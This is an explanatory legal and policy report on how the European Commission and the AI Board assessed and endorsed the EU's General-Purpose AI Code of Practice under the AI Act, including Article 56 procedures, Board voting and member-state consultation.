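# How EU Member States and the Commission Assessed and Endorsed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

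## The AI Act, the Code and the bodies that judged it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary rulebook for companies that supply large AI models in the European Union. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, on which each member state has one representative, declared the Code adequate. On its page about the Board, the Commission calls the Code "an adequate voluntary tool" for showing compliance with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The duties the Code covers began to apply on 2 August 2025.

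Companies received the final text of the Code about three weeks before the rules began to apply, and official confirmation that it was adequate one day before. The short notice was less harsh because the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until 2 August 2026.

### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

The AI Act treats a model separately from the products that firms build on it. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many kinds of downstream product. Large language models are the standard example. The definition excludes models that are still in research or prototyping and not yet on the market. The "provider" is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether paid or free.

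Some of these models carry systemic risk, which is large-scale risk specific to "high-impact capabilities" (those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models). The harm may be to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale through the chain of firms and users that depend on the model.

Since that definition is relative, the bar rises as the best models improve. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* also sets out fixed thresholds. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a threshold the Commission is reviewing.

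Article 53 puts four duties on every provider of a general-purpose model. In the European Commission's *Article 53*, a consolidated text from July 2026, the provider must:

- keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model, including how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give firms that build the model into their own products enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act;
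- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for finding and respecting the opt-outs with which rightsholders reserve their works;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office.

A provider is exempt from the first two duties if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and makes the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the architecture and the usage information public. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

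Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. They must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay. Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. They must also adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Separately, providers must notify the Commission that they have such a model.

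### Why the Act relies on a code

Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act set out what a provider must do but give very little detail on how to do it. For example, they don't specify how much detail is sufficient in a training summary or which evaluations reflect the state of the art. In EU product law, harmonised standards usually supply these details. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes the Act in *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* as product-safety legislation that relies heavily on such standards. The Commission requests them, European standards bodies such as CEN (the European Committee for Standardization) write them, and the Commission then cites them in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities take it to comply with the law unless someone shows otherwise.

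No harmonised standards exist yet for general-purpose AI models. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for the European Parliament, expected them only "in a few years". Progress on standards for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes AI in some medical devices, gives little reason to expect them sooner. The Commission first requested those standards in 2023. Their delay was among the reasons for the amendment of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), under which the main high-risk rules start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

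Articles 53 and 55 allow providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available, and the Code serves that purpose. A provider that uses neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. As a result, the first detailed interpretation of the law came from a process the Commission organised rather than from the standards bodies.

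### Three chapters and twelve commitments

Digital Policy Alert, in *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, counts twelve commitments across the Code's three chapters. Transparency and copyright have one commitment each, and safety and security has ten. Marcelin and Apraxine count 40 measures under these commitments.

The Transparency chapter is for all providers of general-purpose models and covers the first two duties of Article 53. Signatories commit to draw up documentation, keep it current and give it to those entitled to see it. The chapter includes a Model Documentation Form so that providers can record all the information in one place. The Commission issued a separate, mandatory template for the public summary of training content.

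The Copyright chapter, which also applies to every provider, turns the duty to have a copyright policy into five measures. A signatory writes and applies the policy, and its web crawlers collect only content to which they have lawful access. It takes technical steps against output that infringes copyright and forbids infringing uses in its terms. It names a contact to whom rightsholders can complain. The most disputed measure covers opt-outs and requires crawlers to obey robots.txt, a file listing what automated visitors to a website may fetch, and other suitable machine-readable signals. Marcelin and Apraxine explain that robots.txt was not designed for this purpose, and that rightsholders find it too crude but have not agreed on a replacement.

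The Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk. The first of its ten commitments is to adopt a Safety and Security Framework, the provider's standing plan for managing systemic risk. The next three are to identify a particular model's risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. Two more cover safety and security mitigations. The last four require the provider to report on each model to the AI Office, assign responsibility for risk inside the company, report serious incidents, and keep records and publish some of them.

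The Code leaves the important first judgement of whether risks are acceptable to the provider, but a regulator can challenge the provider's reasoning. According to the law firm Kennedys, the provider must be able to demonstrate why the risks are acceptable, given their level and the mitigations in place. It must also run lighter evaluations at trigger points in the model's life and review the Framework at least every 12 months.

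Providers can sign the chapters separately. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It lists xAI as a signatory of only the Safety and Security chapter, so xAI has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright in another way. Meta refused to sign.

The European Commission maintains in its questions and answers on the Code that the Code creates no new obligations and extends no existing ones. But in July 2025, some model providers and other large technology companies publicly complained that it contained measures that went beyond the Act. Their complaint is directly relevant to the Code's adequacy because the assessors had to compare the Code with the duties in the Act.

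### The chairs, the AI Office and the Board

The experts who wrote the Code were the chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups (here together called "the chairs"). One group dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three dealt with identifying and assessing systemic risk, mitigating it technically, and governing it inside a company. All thirteen experts presented the third draft under their names. Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert, Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the groups, with Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard, Marta Ziosi, Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar, Alexander Zacherl, Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel as vice-chairs.

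They served as independent experts and did not represent governments or companies. The AI Office chose them from among applicants, and under the European Commission's call for participants they were responsible for synthesising everyone else's submissions. By the Commission's count, the process involved over 1,400 participants, more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

The AI Office is part of the Commission, and under Article 3 any reference to the AI Office in the Act means the Commission. The Commission also has exclusive power to supervise general-purpose models. It therefore recruited the drafters, ran the drafting, assessed the result and now supervises the companies that signed. Of the two bodies that declared the Code adequate, only the Board came from outside the Commission, though nothing about this arrangement was hidden or improper.

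Member states judged the Code through the AI Board. Under the rules in the European Commission's *Article 65*, each state designates one representative for three years, renewable once, and must choose someone with the relevant powers at home. The representatives therefore answer to their own governments, and one of them chairs the Board. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy authority, attends as an observer, as do Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The AI Office, which organised the Code, attends without a vote, but it also provides the Board's secretariat, convenes meetings at the chair's request and prepares the agenda.

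### Timeline, August 2024 to December 2026

The Act set 2 May 2025 as the deadline for a finished code. The AI Office hoped at the opening plenary to finish earlier, and the European Commission's announcement of that meeting gave April 2025 as the expected date, but the code was not finished by either date.

Accounts of the reason for the delay differ. The AI Office told participants, in a message reproduced by Lexis+, a legal information service, that it had prioritised longer feedback cycles, which all stakeholders had requested, and wanted to allow four weeks for consultation on its guidelines. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers get confirmation of delays to EU code of practice*, also attributed the delay to the effort to secure the support of major AI companies amid pressure from the US government. Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI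 Code of Practice’* described an intense lobbying campaign by the digital giants. These accounts are broadly compatible, since an organiser that wanted reluctant companies to sign would also arrange longer rounds of feedback.

The Code came out in July. The European Commission's press release, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), described endorsement by the member states and the Commission as a future step. Guidelines on who counts as a provider of a general-purpose model followed on 18 July, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. On 3 July, The Star's *Code of practice to help firms comply with AI rules may apply* (2025) had reported that the Board was discussing when to implement the Code, with the end of 2025 under consideration.

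If no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, Article 56 of the AI Act allowed the Commission to write common rules itself through an implementing act, a binding measure that sets out in detail how an EU law applies.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | European Union |
| 30 September 2024 | Nearly 1,000 participants join the opening plenary | European Commission |
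| 14 November 2024 | First draft of the Code | CSIS |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | European Commission |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | European Commission |
| 2 May 2025 | The legal deadline passes without a final Code | Marcelin and Apraxine |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the final Code | European Commission |
| 1 August 2025 | The Commission and the Board declare the Code adequate | European Commission |
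| 2 August 2025 | The duties in Articles 53 and 55 begin to apply; models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 | European Commission |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment of 8 July 2026 enters into force and changes how the Commission and the Board assess codes | European Union |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models begins | European Commission |
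| 18 November 2026 | The Board holds its tenth meeting, the last before December 2026 | European Commission |

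## What Article 56 asked the Commission and the Board to assess

Article 56 of the AI Act has nine paragraphs, and only paragraph 6 deals with judging a finished code. The others set out who helps to write a code, what it should contain and what the Commission can do if the effort fails. The original wording, in the EU AI Act's *Article 56 Codes of practice* (2024), applied in 2025.

Paragraph 1 makes the AI Office responsible for encouraging and facilitating codes at EU level. Paragraph 2 sets the minimum content. The AI Office and the Board "shall aim to ensure" that codes cover at least the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, including four issues:

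- how providers keep their documentation up to date as technology and markets change;
- how much detail the summary of training content needs;
- what types of systemic risk exist at EU level and, where appropriate, where they come from;
- how providers assess and manage those risks, in proportion to them and with regard to their severity and probability.

Under paragraph 3, the AI Office may invite providers and national authorities to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and independent experts "may support the process". In practice, thirteen experts wrote the Code. Under paragraph 4, a code should set clear objectives, contain commitments or measures that achieve them, include performance indicators "as appropriate", and take due account of everyone with an interest, including the people AI affects.

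Paragraph 5 covers participants' regular reports to the AI Office, with lighter requirements for smaller companies. Paragraph 7 allows the AI Office to invite providers to sign the code, and those without systemic-risk models may limit their commitments to the obligations in Article 53. Paragraph 8 provides for updating the code as standards emerge, and paragraph 9 sets the deadlines.

### The two procedures in paragraph 6

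Paragraph 6 sets out two procedures, one in each subparagraph. Under the first, the adequacy assessment, the AI Office and the Board must assess whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 and publish their assessment of its adequacy. They must also keep monitoring whether the code achieves its objectives.

Under the second subparagraph, the Commission may approve a code by implementing act and "give it a general validity within the Union". It must adopt the act through the examination procedure, in which a committee of member states votes on the draft.

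Under paragraph 6, only an implementing act can give the Code general validity; an adequacy assessment can't. Even specialists confuse the two procedures. The law firm Latham & Watkins, for example, writes that the Commission and the Board endorsed the Code through "so-called adequacy decisions" and that the Code therefore has general validity. Lawyers also disagree about which procedure counts as the "approval" mentioned in other articles of the Act, which mainly affects what signatories gain.

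### How the examination procedure works

The EU AI Act's *Article 98 Committee procedure* (2024) provides for a committee governed by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011), which sets general rules for how member states control the Commission's implementing powers. For a code of practice, the Commission would start the procedure by submitting a draft implementing act. A Commission representative chairs the committee without voting and sends members the draft, normally at least 14 days before they meet. Any member may suggest amendments until the committee delivers its opinion. The chair may present revised versions and must seek the solution with the widest support. A government unhappy with part of a code would therefore have had a formal opportunity to negotiate over its approval.

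The committee then votes by qualified majority, which the EU treaties set at 55% of member states (15 of 27) that together represent at least 65% of the EU's population. A negative opinion requires the same majority as a positive one, and if neither side reaches it, the committee delivers no opinion. If the first vote goes badly for the Commission, it can turn to an appeal committee, which also consists of member states and votes by the same majority.

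| Result of the vote | In the committee | In the appeal committee |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified majority in favour | The Commission must adopt the act | The Commission must adopt the act |
| Qualified majority against | The Commission may not adopt it, but can return with an amended draft within two months or appeal within one month | The Commission may not adopt it |
| Neither | The Commission may adopt it, unless an exception applies | The Commission may adopt it |

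The bottom row has three exceptions. The Commission may not go ahead without an opinion if a simple majority of members (14 states) opposes the draft, if the underlying law forbids it, or if the act concerns certain subjects, including taxation, financial services and the protection of human health or safety. Article 98 contains no such prohibition. The health and safety exception is harder to rule out, because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health and safety. A member state could therefore have argued that the exception covers an act approving the Safety and Security chapter. Even then, the Commission could have gone to the appeal committee and would have been free to act if that committee gave no opinion.

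Member states would therefore have had a vote, but it would have bound the Commission only if they largely agreed. According to a summary on Parltrack, a website that tracks EU legislation, the appeal committee discussed twelve draft acts on health and consumer policy in 2018. It delivered no opinion on any of them, and the Commission adopted eleven.

Still, a qualified majority can permanently block an implementing act, whereas Article 56 has no rule that lets a majority of the Board stop the Commission from treating a code as adequate. The committee's work is also better documented, because the Commission must keep a register that includes the voting results, and any member can have its position recorded in the minutes. If the European Parliament or the Council (the member states' ministers) objects that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers, the Commission must review the draft but need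 not withdraw it.

The Commission might have been able to take this route in July 2025. It had already adopted at least one implementing act under the AI Act, a March 2025 act on the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The European Union's *Article 8 Rules of procedure* (2025) is part of that act. The Code came out 22 days before 1 August, which left just enough time for a committee meeting at 14 days' notice, but not for an appeal.

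### Common rules as the fallback

Paragraph 9 set no penalty for missing the May deadline. But if a code "cannot be finalised" by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office deems it inadequate after the assessment, the Commission may set common rules for Articles 53 and 55 itself through an implementing act. The examination procedure applies to those rules too, so member states could have had a formal vote on them, though it was unclear whether they would get one on a successful code.

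Providers had good reason to fear this outcome. Common rules would be legally binding, unlike a code, and Article 56 does not guarantee providers a role in writing them. Even providers that disliked the drafts therefore had an interest in a code they could accept.

The Commission had its own reasons to avoid the fallback of writing common rules. It would have had to produce the technical detail for which it had recruited outside experts, and then get the committee's approval. It could not have finished in time. If the AI Office had found the Code inadequate on 1 August, the duties would have begun the next day with neither a code nor common rules to explain them, probably for months. Member states also had reason to avoid this gap, because it would have affected their own companies. The chairs knew that the Commission could replace their text if it failed the assessment.

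The fallback therefore put pressure on everyone to finish a code, and by late July it also put pressure on the assessors to accept the one they had. Anyone who thought the Code was flawed had to compare it with having no code in August, rather than with a better one. The year without fines made this only somewhat less alarming.

The Act also gave no date for the assessment itself. Deloitte, the professional services firm, expected formal endorsement only by the end of 2025. Had the assessors waited that long, neither condition in paragraph 9 would have applied in August, because the Code was final and nobody had found it inadequate. Recital 117, one of the explanatory statements at the front of the Act, instead allows for common rules if a code "is not deemed adequate" by the time the Act applies, which would include a code that nobody has assessed yet. But recitals only help lawyers interpret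 an EU law and can't override its articles, so the Commission would probably have had no assessed code and no power to replace the Code with common rules.

### What the Board can do and how it votes

The Board's general role is advisory. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 66 Tasks of the Board* (2024), it "shall advise and assist" the Commission and the member states. It may issue written opinions on codes of practice, either at the Commission's request or on its own initiative. Recital 149 describes its tasks as advisory, and the European AI Board's *Rules of Procedure of the European Artificial Intelligence Board* (2024) describe it as "an independent advisory group". Article 56(6) does not fit this role neatly, because it has the Board assess codes alongside the AI Office and does not mention advice.

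Member states adopt the Board's rules of procedure by a two-thirds majority. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU countries make significant changes to AI Board's procedures, structure* that national representatives had significantly amended the draft rules, including those on decision-making, to try to reduce the Commission's influence. They were due to adopt the text at a meeting on 10 September 2024, which the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Board kicks off work on uptake of AI* (2024) describes as the Board's first official meeting.

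In the adopted version, each state has one vote. The Board aims for consensus, which the chair may declare without a vote if no member objects. Any member can demand a formal vote, and the proposal then needs a simple majority of the Board's members (14 of 27), so one state can't block it alone. The European AI Board's published minutes show that members approved the mandates of several sub-groups by consensus at one meeting, where they also set up a new sub-group to review the rules of procedure.

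The Board can also decide in writing. Members then have at least five working days to respond, the Board cannot decide by consensus, and a member who does not reply counts as agreeing. In a meeting, a vote requires a majority of all members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. A proposal with lukewarm support thus has a better chance in writing. A written vote moves to a meeting only if a simple majority of members asks for it. In the examination procedure, a single member's request is enough to end a written vote, unless the underlying law provides otherwise.

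Large states also carry less weight in the Board than they would in a qualified-majority vote on an implementing act. France and Germany hold two of the Board's 27 votes, though they have about a third of the EU's population. In a qualified-majority vote, they and two more states of modest size could have blocked a positive opinion on the act, though not the act itself.

The AI Office does much of the Board's routine work. It convenes meetings, prepares the agenda with the chair (from Poland in the first half of 2025, from Denmark in the second), and sends out documents seven days before a meeting, or three in urgent cases if the chair agrees. It also drafts the minutes under the chair's responsibility and chairs the sub-groups, whose members may elect a co-chair. A simple majority of states can require a meeting, and if three states make a reasoned request for an agenda item, the AI Office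 "should" add it. But the national officials who had to judge the Code still depended for their papers and timetable on the AI Office, which had organised the drafting.

On 1 August 2025, neither Article 56 nor the articles on the Board formally applied. The EU AI Act's *Article 66* took effect only on 2 August 2025. KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), a notice from a German commission on workplace safety and standards, lists the chapters on general-purpose models and on governance in the same group of early start dates. The timing seems to have made little practical difference, because signatories had no duties to demonstrate compliance with until 2 August.

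### If the Board and the AI Office disagree

Paragraph 6 names two assessors, the AI Office and the Board, but refers to a single "assessment" and has no rule for disagreement between them. For example, it does not establish whether the Code would have been adequate if 14 states had voted that it did not cover Article 55 while the AI Office found that it did.

The text of Article 56 gives decent support for the view that the Commission could not ignore a negative vote by the Board. Paragraph 6 uses one verb to give both bodies the same duty. Other paragraphs, such as 5 and 8, name only the AI Office, so the legislators presumably meant something by adding the Board here. The addition would have very little effect if the Commission could ignore a negative vote.

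The case for the Commission is that the Board is only an advisory body elsewhere in the Act. Paragraph 9 also makes the fallback to common rules depend on the AI Office's finding alone, and recital 117 likewise mentions only the AI Office. On that wording, the Board's vote, whether positive or negative, would not have determined whether common rules could be adopted.

The wording of paragraph 6 seems to favour the reading that requires both bodies to agree, but the Commission, as the sole supervisor of general-purpose models, would have had more power in practice. A provider that followed a code the Commission had accepted would have had little to fear from the Commission, even if the Board had disagreed. The dispute would have become serious if a rightsholder or a competitor had taken it to court. The amended text of *Article 56*, in force since July 2026, removes the problem by leaving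 the assessment to the Commission, which must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

The original text also has no rule for what happens if the Board fails to reach 14 votes for any view. Paragraph 6 does not specify whether a code can pass in part if the assessors find one chapter adequate and another inadequate. There is no procedure for withdrawing a positive assessment, although the duty of regular monitoring implies that the assessors could change their minds.

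### What it means to "cover the obligations"

The test in paragraph 6 is whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. On a narrow reading, the assessors need only check that each obligation has a corresponding commitment. On a broader reading, they must also decide whether carrying out the commitments would be enough to meet the obligations. For example, a code whose cybersecurity chapter required only a strong password would satisfy only the narrow reading.

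The structure of paragraph 6 gives the narrow reading some support. It separates assessing coverage from monitoring over time whether the code achieves its objectives, which may mean that the legislators wanted a quick check at the start and a judgement of quality later, once there was experience to draw on. But the same paragraph describes the published result as an assessment of "adequacy", and a measure that addresses a duty badly is hard to call adequate.

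Paragraph 2 is a stronger argument against a pure matching exercise. It uses the same verb, "cover", and includes standards of quality in what a code must cover. The training summary's level of detail must be "adequate", and the measures for managing systemic risk must be proportionate and reflect the risks' severity and probability. An assessor can't check for those things without judging the measures themselves. One counter-argument is that paragraph 2 only obliges the AI Office and the Board to "aim to ensure" this result while a code is being drafted. Even so, it would be strange for "cover" to mean something much weaker in paragraph 6.

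Strict matching would also have caused trouble for the Code itself. Paragraph 2 lists the level of detail for the training summary, but the Code does not settle it because the Commission dealt with it in a separate template. *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, in the law journal MediaLaws, summarises the Commission's assessment. In its account, the Commission matched the Code's chapters to the first three duties of Article 53 and to Article 55, with no mention of the fourth duty, the training summary. Leaving out a listed issue is defensible if another instrument covers it, but accepting the omission on that basis takes judgement.

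Even where the draft code addressed an obligation at length, people could disagree about whether it covered the whole obligation. In March 2025, representatives of the institutions that had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) objected that the draft made it "entirely voluntary" for providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate various risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The draft had plenty of material on assessing systemic risk, which Article 55 requires. But the negotiators thought part of the duty was missing, because they regarded the risks to rights and democracy as systemic risks that the most powerful providers must address.

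So even the narrow test depends on first deciding what each duty includes, and the Act is vague about that. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an analysis of the second draft and its legal basis, argues that ambiguities in the legal text give the AI Office substantial discretion. The coverage test is an example, since the body that applies it also decides how much the code must cover.

The standards in paragraph 4 (clear objectives, measures that achieve them, due account of affected people) fall outside Articles 53 and 55. They are not obligations of providers, and paragraph 6 doesn't refer to them, so a strict assessor could have left them out. According to MediaLaws, the Commission chose to include them and found the Code satisfactory on each. It accepted the absence of performance indicators for the time being because implementation was at an early stage and the participants varied in capacity.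 The words "as appropriate" in paragraph 4 allow for that, but they also make it difficult to say which omissions would cause a code to fail.

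## How member states were consulted while the Code was drafted

The AI Office had planned the drafting of the Code before the Board formally met. On 30 July 2024 it invited applications to take part, with three drafting rounds already scheduled. The Board held its first official meeting on 10 September and spent much of it on its own organisation. Members also heard a progress update on the Commission's first tasks under the AI Act and agreed a plan to set up sub-groups in phases. The European Commission's *Member States' nominations for 'Phase III' AI Board sub-groups* (2025) shows that the AI Office was still carrying out this plan when it wrote the document.

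The steering group on general-purpose AI, one of the early sub-groups, brings together national experts from all 27 member states. It gave governments their most direct access to the people writing the Code, but it started late. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the group first met on 27 November 2024, when the chairs presented the first draft. By then the draft had been public for almost two weeks, and the Code's working groups had already discussed it.

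Governments could also take part through the working groups and provider workshops, where the Commission counts representatives of member states among the roughly 1,000 stakeholders. National officials could presumably comment there on the same terms as other participants.

The chairs attended a meeting of the Board itself on 10 December. The Code was one of many subjects at the full-day meeting, which Hungary chaired. The European Commission's *Second meeting of the AI Board* (2024) also lists AI literacy, cooperation with Singapore, guidelines on prohibited AI practices, and national plans from Malta, Finland and Slovenia. The second draft came out nine days later, and the chairs also had 354 written submissions on the first draft to work through, so an objection that a member first raised on 10 December had little chance of changing the second draft.

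In the next round, participants had until 15 January 2025 to comment in writing, and the Commission scheduled a meeting between the chairs and the steering group for later that month. The third draft did not appear until 11 March, which left the chairs several weeks to use any feedback from the national experts, so the later meeting did not necessarily put governments at a disadvantage.

### The meeting of 24 March 2025

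The Board next met in Brussels on 24 March 2025, chaired by Poland. The official minutes, the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025), list every member state except Romania as a participant. Members spent much of the day on other business, comparing their plans for enforcing the Act at home and hearing Henna Virkkunen present the Commission's forthcoming action plan on AI.

The AI Office reported on the Code as one of seven pieces of work under an item on "recent and upcoming AI Act deliverables". The others included the template for summaries of training content, guidelines on high-risk systems and the planning of an advisory forum. The third draft of the Code had by then been public for 13 days.

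According to the minutes, which cover the discussion in four sentences, members welcomed the progress and the recent changes in the draft. Several called for more consultation of member states and longer consultation periods. Members also wanted simple explanatory material to go with the more technical guidelines.

The "several" members who complained about consultation could be three states or ten. They may have had the Commission's guidelines in mind as much as the Code, because the item covered seven pieces of work. But the complaint comes directly after the comments on the third draft of the Code, and the first follow-up step was to be an online technical briefing on 3 April, where the AI Office would present the draft to the Board and the steering group and discuss it with them. A separate briefing on 28 April would cover the guidelines on prohibited practices and on the definition of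 an AI system.

The April briefing came at the end of the third round. According to the Commission's timeline, the working groups met in the week of 17 March, model providers had their workshops in the week of 24 March, and a plenary summed up the discussions on 28 March. Participants had to send written comments by 30 March, four days before the briefing.

Still, the chairs had plenty of time to act on what they heard in April, because they kept revising until July. The number of commitments fell from 18 in the third draft to 12 in the final Code. Members also got some of the extra time they wanted when the AI Office let the May deadline pass.

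The Board's fourth meeting, on 30 June 2025, was its last before the Commission published the Code ten days later. In March, members had reserved time at the June meeting for technical standards and the Commission's action plan.

### Why national positions are hard to trace

The March minutes do not attribute any view on the Code to a named government. The AI Office, which drafts the minutes, referred throughout to "AI Board members" or "several AI Board members". It identified even the member that proposed a new sub-group on the Board's own rules only as "one AI Board representative".

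At the end of the meeting, one member, also unnamed, made suggestions about how detailed the minutes should be, though it is unclear whether this member wanted more detail or less. The Board then agreed that members who want their position in the minutes must explicitly ask for this while speaking. The European AI Board's rules of procedure require "meaningful and complete" minutes, but this means a summary of the discussion, which can be accurate without identifying who said what.

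The omission of a state's name from the minutes is no evidence of what that state thought. The minutes would look the same whether a government said nothing or objected to a measure at length without asking for its objection to be recorded. The phrase "Members welcomed the progress" is just as uninformative about any one state, since it could describe a general mood or a few polite remarks.

Governments are named only where they wanted to be. The positions on record will therefore tend to come from states that had a reason to be seen taking a stand. A government that hoped to secure a change through quiet negotiation had good reason not to ask to be named.

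The steering group's work is even harder to follow. The rules require the AI Office to publish the agenda, participants and minutes of the Board's meetings, but not those of sub-groups. Everyone who attends meetings of either body must also respect the confidentiality of information they obtain there, and the AI Office may redact the Board's minutes, in consultation with the Board's chair, to protect that confidentiality. Anyone can apply for documents under the EU's access-to-documents law, but this won't reveal positions that were never written down.

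Evidence of what a particular government wanted therefore comes mainly from its own statements and from journalists with sources who attended the meetings. A government's statement may simplify what its official argued, and sources usually leak to serve someone's interests.

### How much influence member states had

Alexander Peukert, a law professor who co-chaired the work on the copyright chapter, later concluded that the Board had acted largely as an adviser or even an observer. He also concluded that the national competent authorities, the regulators that enforce the Act in each country, had no influence.

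According to Peukert, member states weren't ready to contribute to the process, mainly because of its timing, but nobody shut them out. The Board and its steering group began work only after the process had started, and probably no national authority was operational before it ended. The AI Office also moved faster than governments could follow.

The Commission described the process differently. In a version of its page on the Code from 29 March 2025, it wrote that "close involvement" of member states' representatives "is ensured throughout the process, via the AI Board". Five days earlier, several of those representatives had called for more consultation.

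The meeting calendar partly supports the Commission's account. Every drafting round included at least one scheduled meeting where national representatives could discuss the Code, and in the first round the chairs appeared before both the steering group and the full Board. But "throughout" overstates the consultation, because the steering group did not meet until after the first draft was released.

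The word "close" is harder to defend, because the Commission describes the steering group and the Board as listeners. It writes that the chairs "presented" the first draft to the steering group and "outlined" their work to the Board, and in its timeline the Board is "debriefed" on progress. The Commission's list of documents that the Board has endorsed includes the adequacy assessment of August 2025 but no opinion on any of the drafts.

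In March 2026 the Board discussed the second draft of a later code, on labelling AI-generated content. The European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* states that this draft incorporated contributions that member states had submitted through the Board. The Commission made no such statement when it published the second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code, or in its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). It may not have thought to mention such contributions, although it did mention the working groups, the written submissions and the provider workshops.

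Good evidence supports Peukert's point about national authorities. In March 2025 governments still had only tentative plans for enforcement, and Board members reported a shortage of resources and trouble finding technical experts. On 28 July 2025, after the Code was published, the AI Office was asking member states to nominate representatives for the sub-group of market surveillance authorities, the regulators that police products on the market. Member states had until 15 September to reply.

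Peukert dates the creation of both the Board and the steering group to the end of 2024. This is right for the steering group, but the Board had held its first official meeting before the Code's opening plenary. From then on, it could have issued a written opinion on a draft. It apparently never did, which may be because governments were unprepared, as Peukert suggests, or because they couldn't agree with one another.

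Peukert's account may be incomplete, because Peukert worked on copyright and may have seen less of the exchanges over the Safety and Security chapter. The chairs also signed a declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting until July 2030 unless the AI Office approves, so Peukert was not free to describe a particular government's intervention.

A government can have influence without saying much in a meeting. The chairs knew that the Board would have to assess their text. Peukert argues that the version of 10 July already reflected the red lines of all the key actors, because the signatures and approval could not otherwise have followed within three weeks. If governments set some of those red lines, they could have told the Commission by telephone, and the Board's minutes would not record it.

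Peukert's judgement is still the more convincing one for the Board as a body. The Commission kept the Board informed from the first draft onwards, but neither the March minutes nor the announcements of the second and third drafts attribute any change in the Code to it. Individual governments may well have differed in how much they achieved outside the Board.

### The European Parliament's access

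Article 56 does not mention the European Parliament, but according to Peukert it was consulted on every draft. On 11 December 2024, the day after they appeared at the Board, the chairs presented their work to a joint working group of the Parliament's committees on the internal market and on civil liberties. Their opening statement to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists their meetings with the Board's members and with the Parliament as a single item.

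The two bodies had roughly similar access to the drafters, although one was legally required to assess the finished Code and the other had no formal role in the process. The AI Office seems to have wanted the support of both. Model providers, who are invited to take part in drawing up codes under Article 56, had reached their fourth round of workshops by late March 2025.

The secretariats of the same two Parliament committees also asked for observer status at the Board's meetings, and on 24 March the Board decided only to analyse the request further. At the same meeting, members agreed by consensus to admit the European Forum for Innovation Facilitators as an observer to a sub-group on regulatory sandboxes (schemes for testing AI under a regulator's supervision).

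The Parliament's side of the process is easier for outsiders to follow. Its working group met on 30 April and 17 June 2025, and the Parliament has a recording of the co-chair's report on both meetings. On 16 July, six days after the Code came out, the Parliament published the reaction of its lead members on the AI Act. They were broadly positive and thought the compromise had kept the core protections despite intense lobbying.

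## The assessment of July and August 2025

The Code had no official standing when it came out on 10 July 2025. The European Commission announced only that it had "received the final version" from the thirteen experts, and wrote on its page about the Code that it and the member states would assess the text in the following weeks. *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), from COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, gave 2 August as the expected deadline.

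The assessment took three weeks, during which the Commission also finished two other documents that providers needed. Its guidelines of 18 July included the first clear statement that providers could rely on a code once the AI Office and the Board had assessed it as adequate. Earlier statements had left open whether providers would also need an implementing act. On 24 July the Commission published the final template for summaries of training content, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Jones Day.

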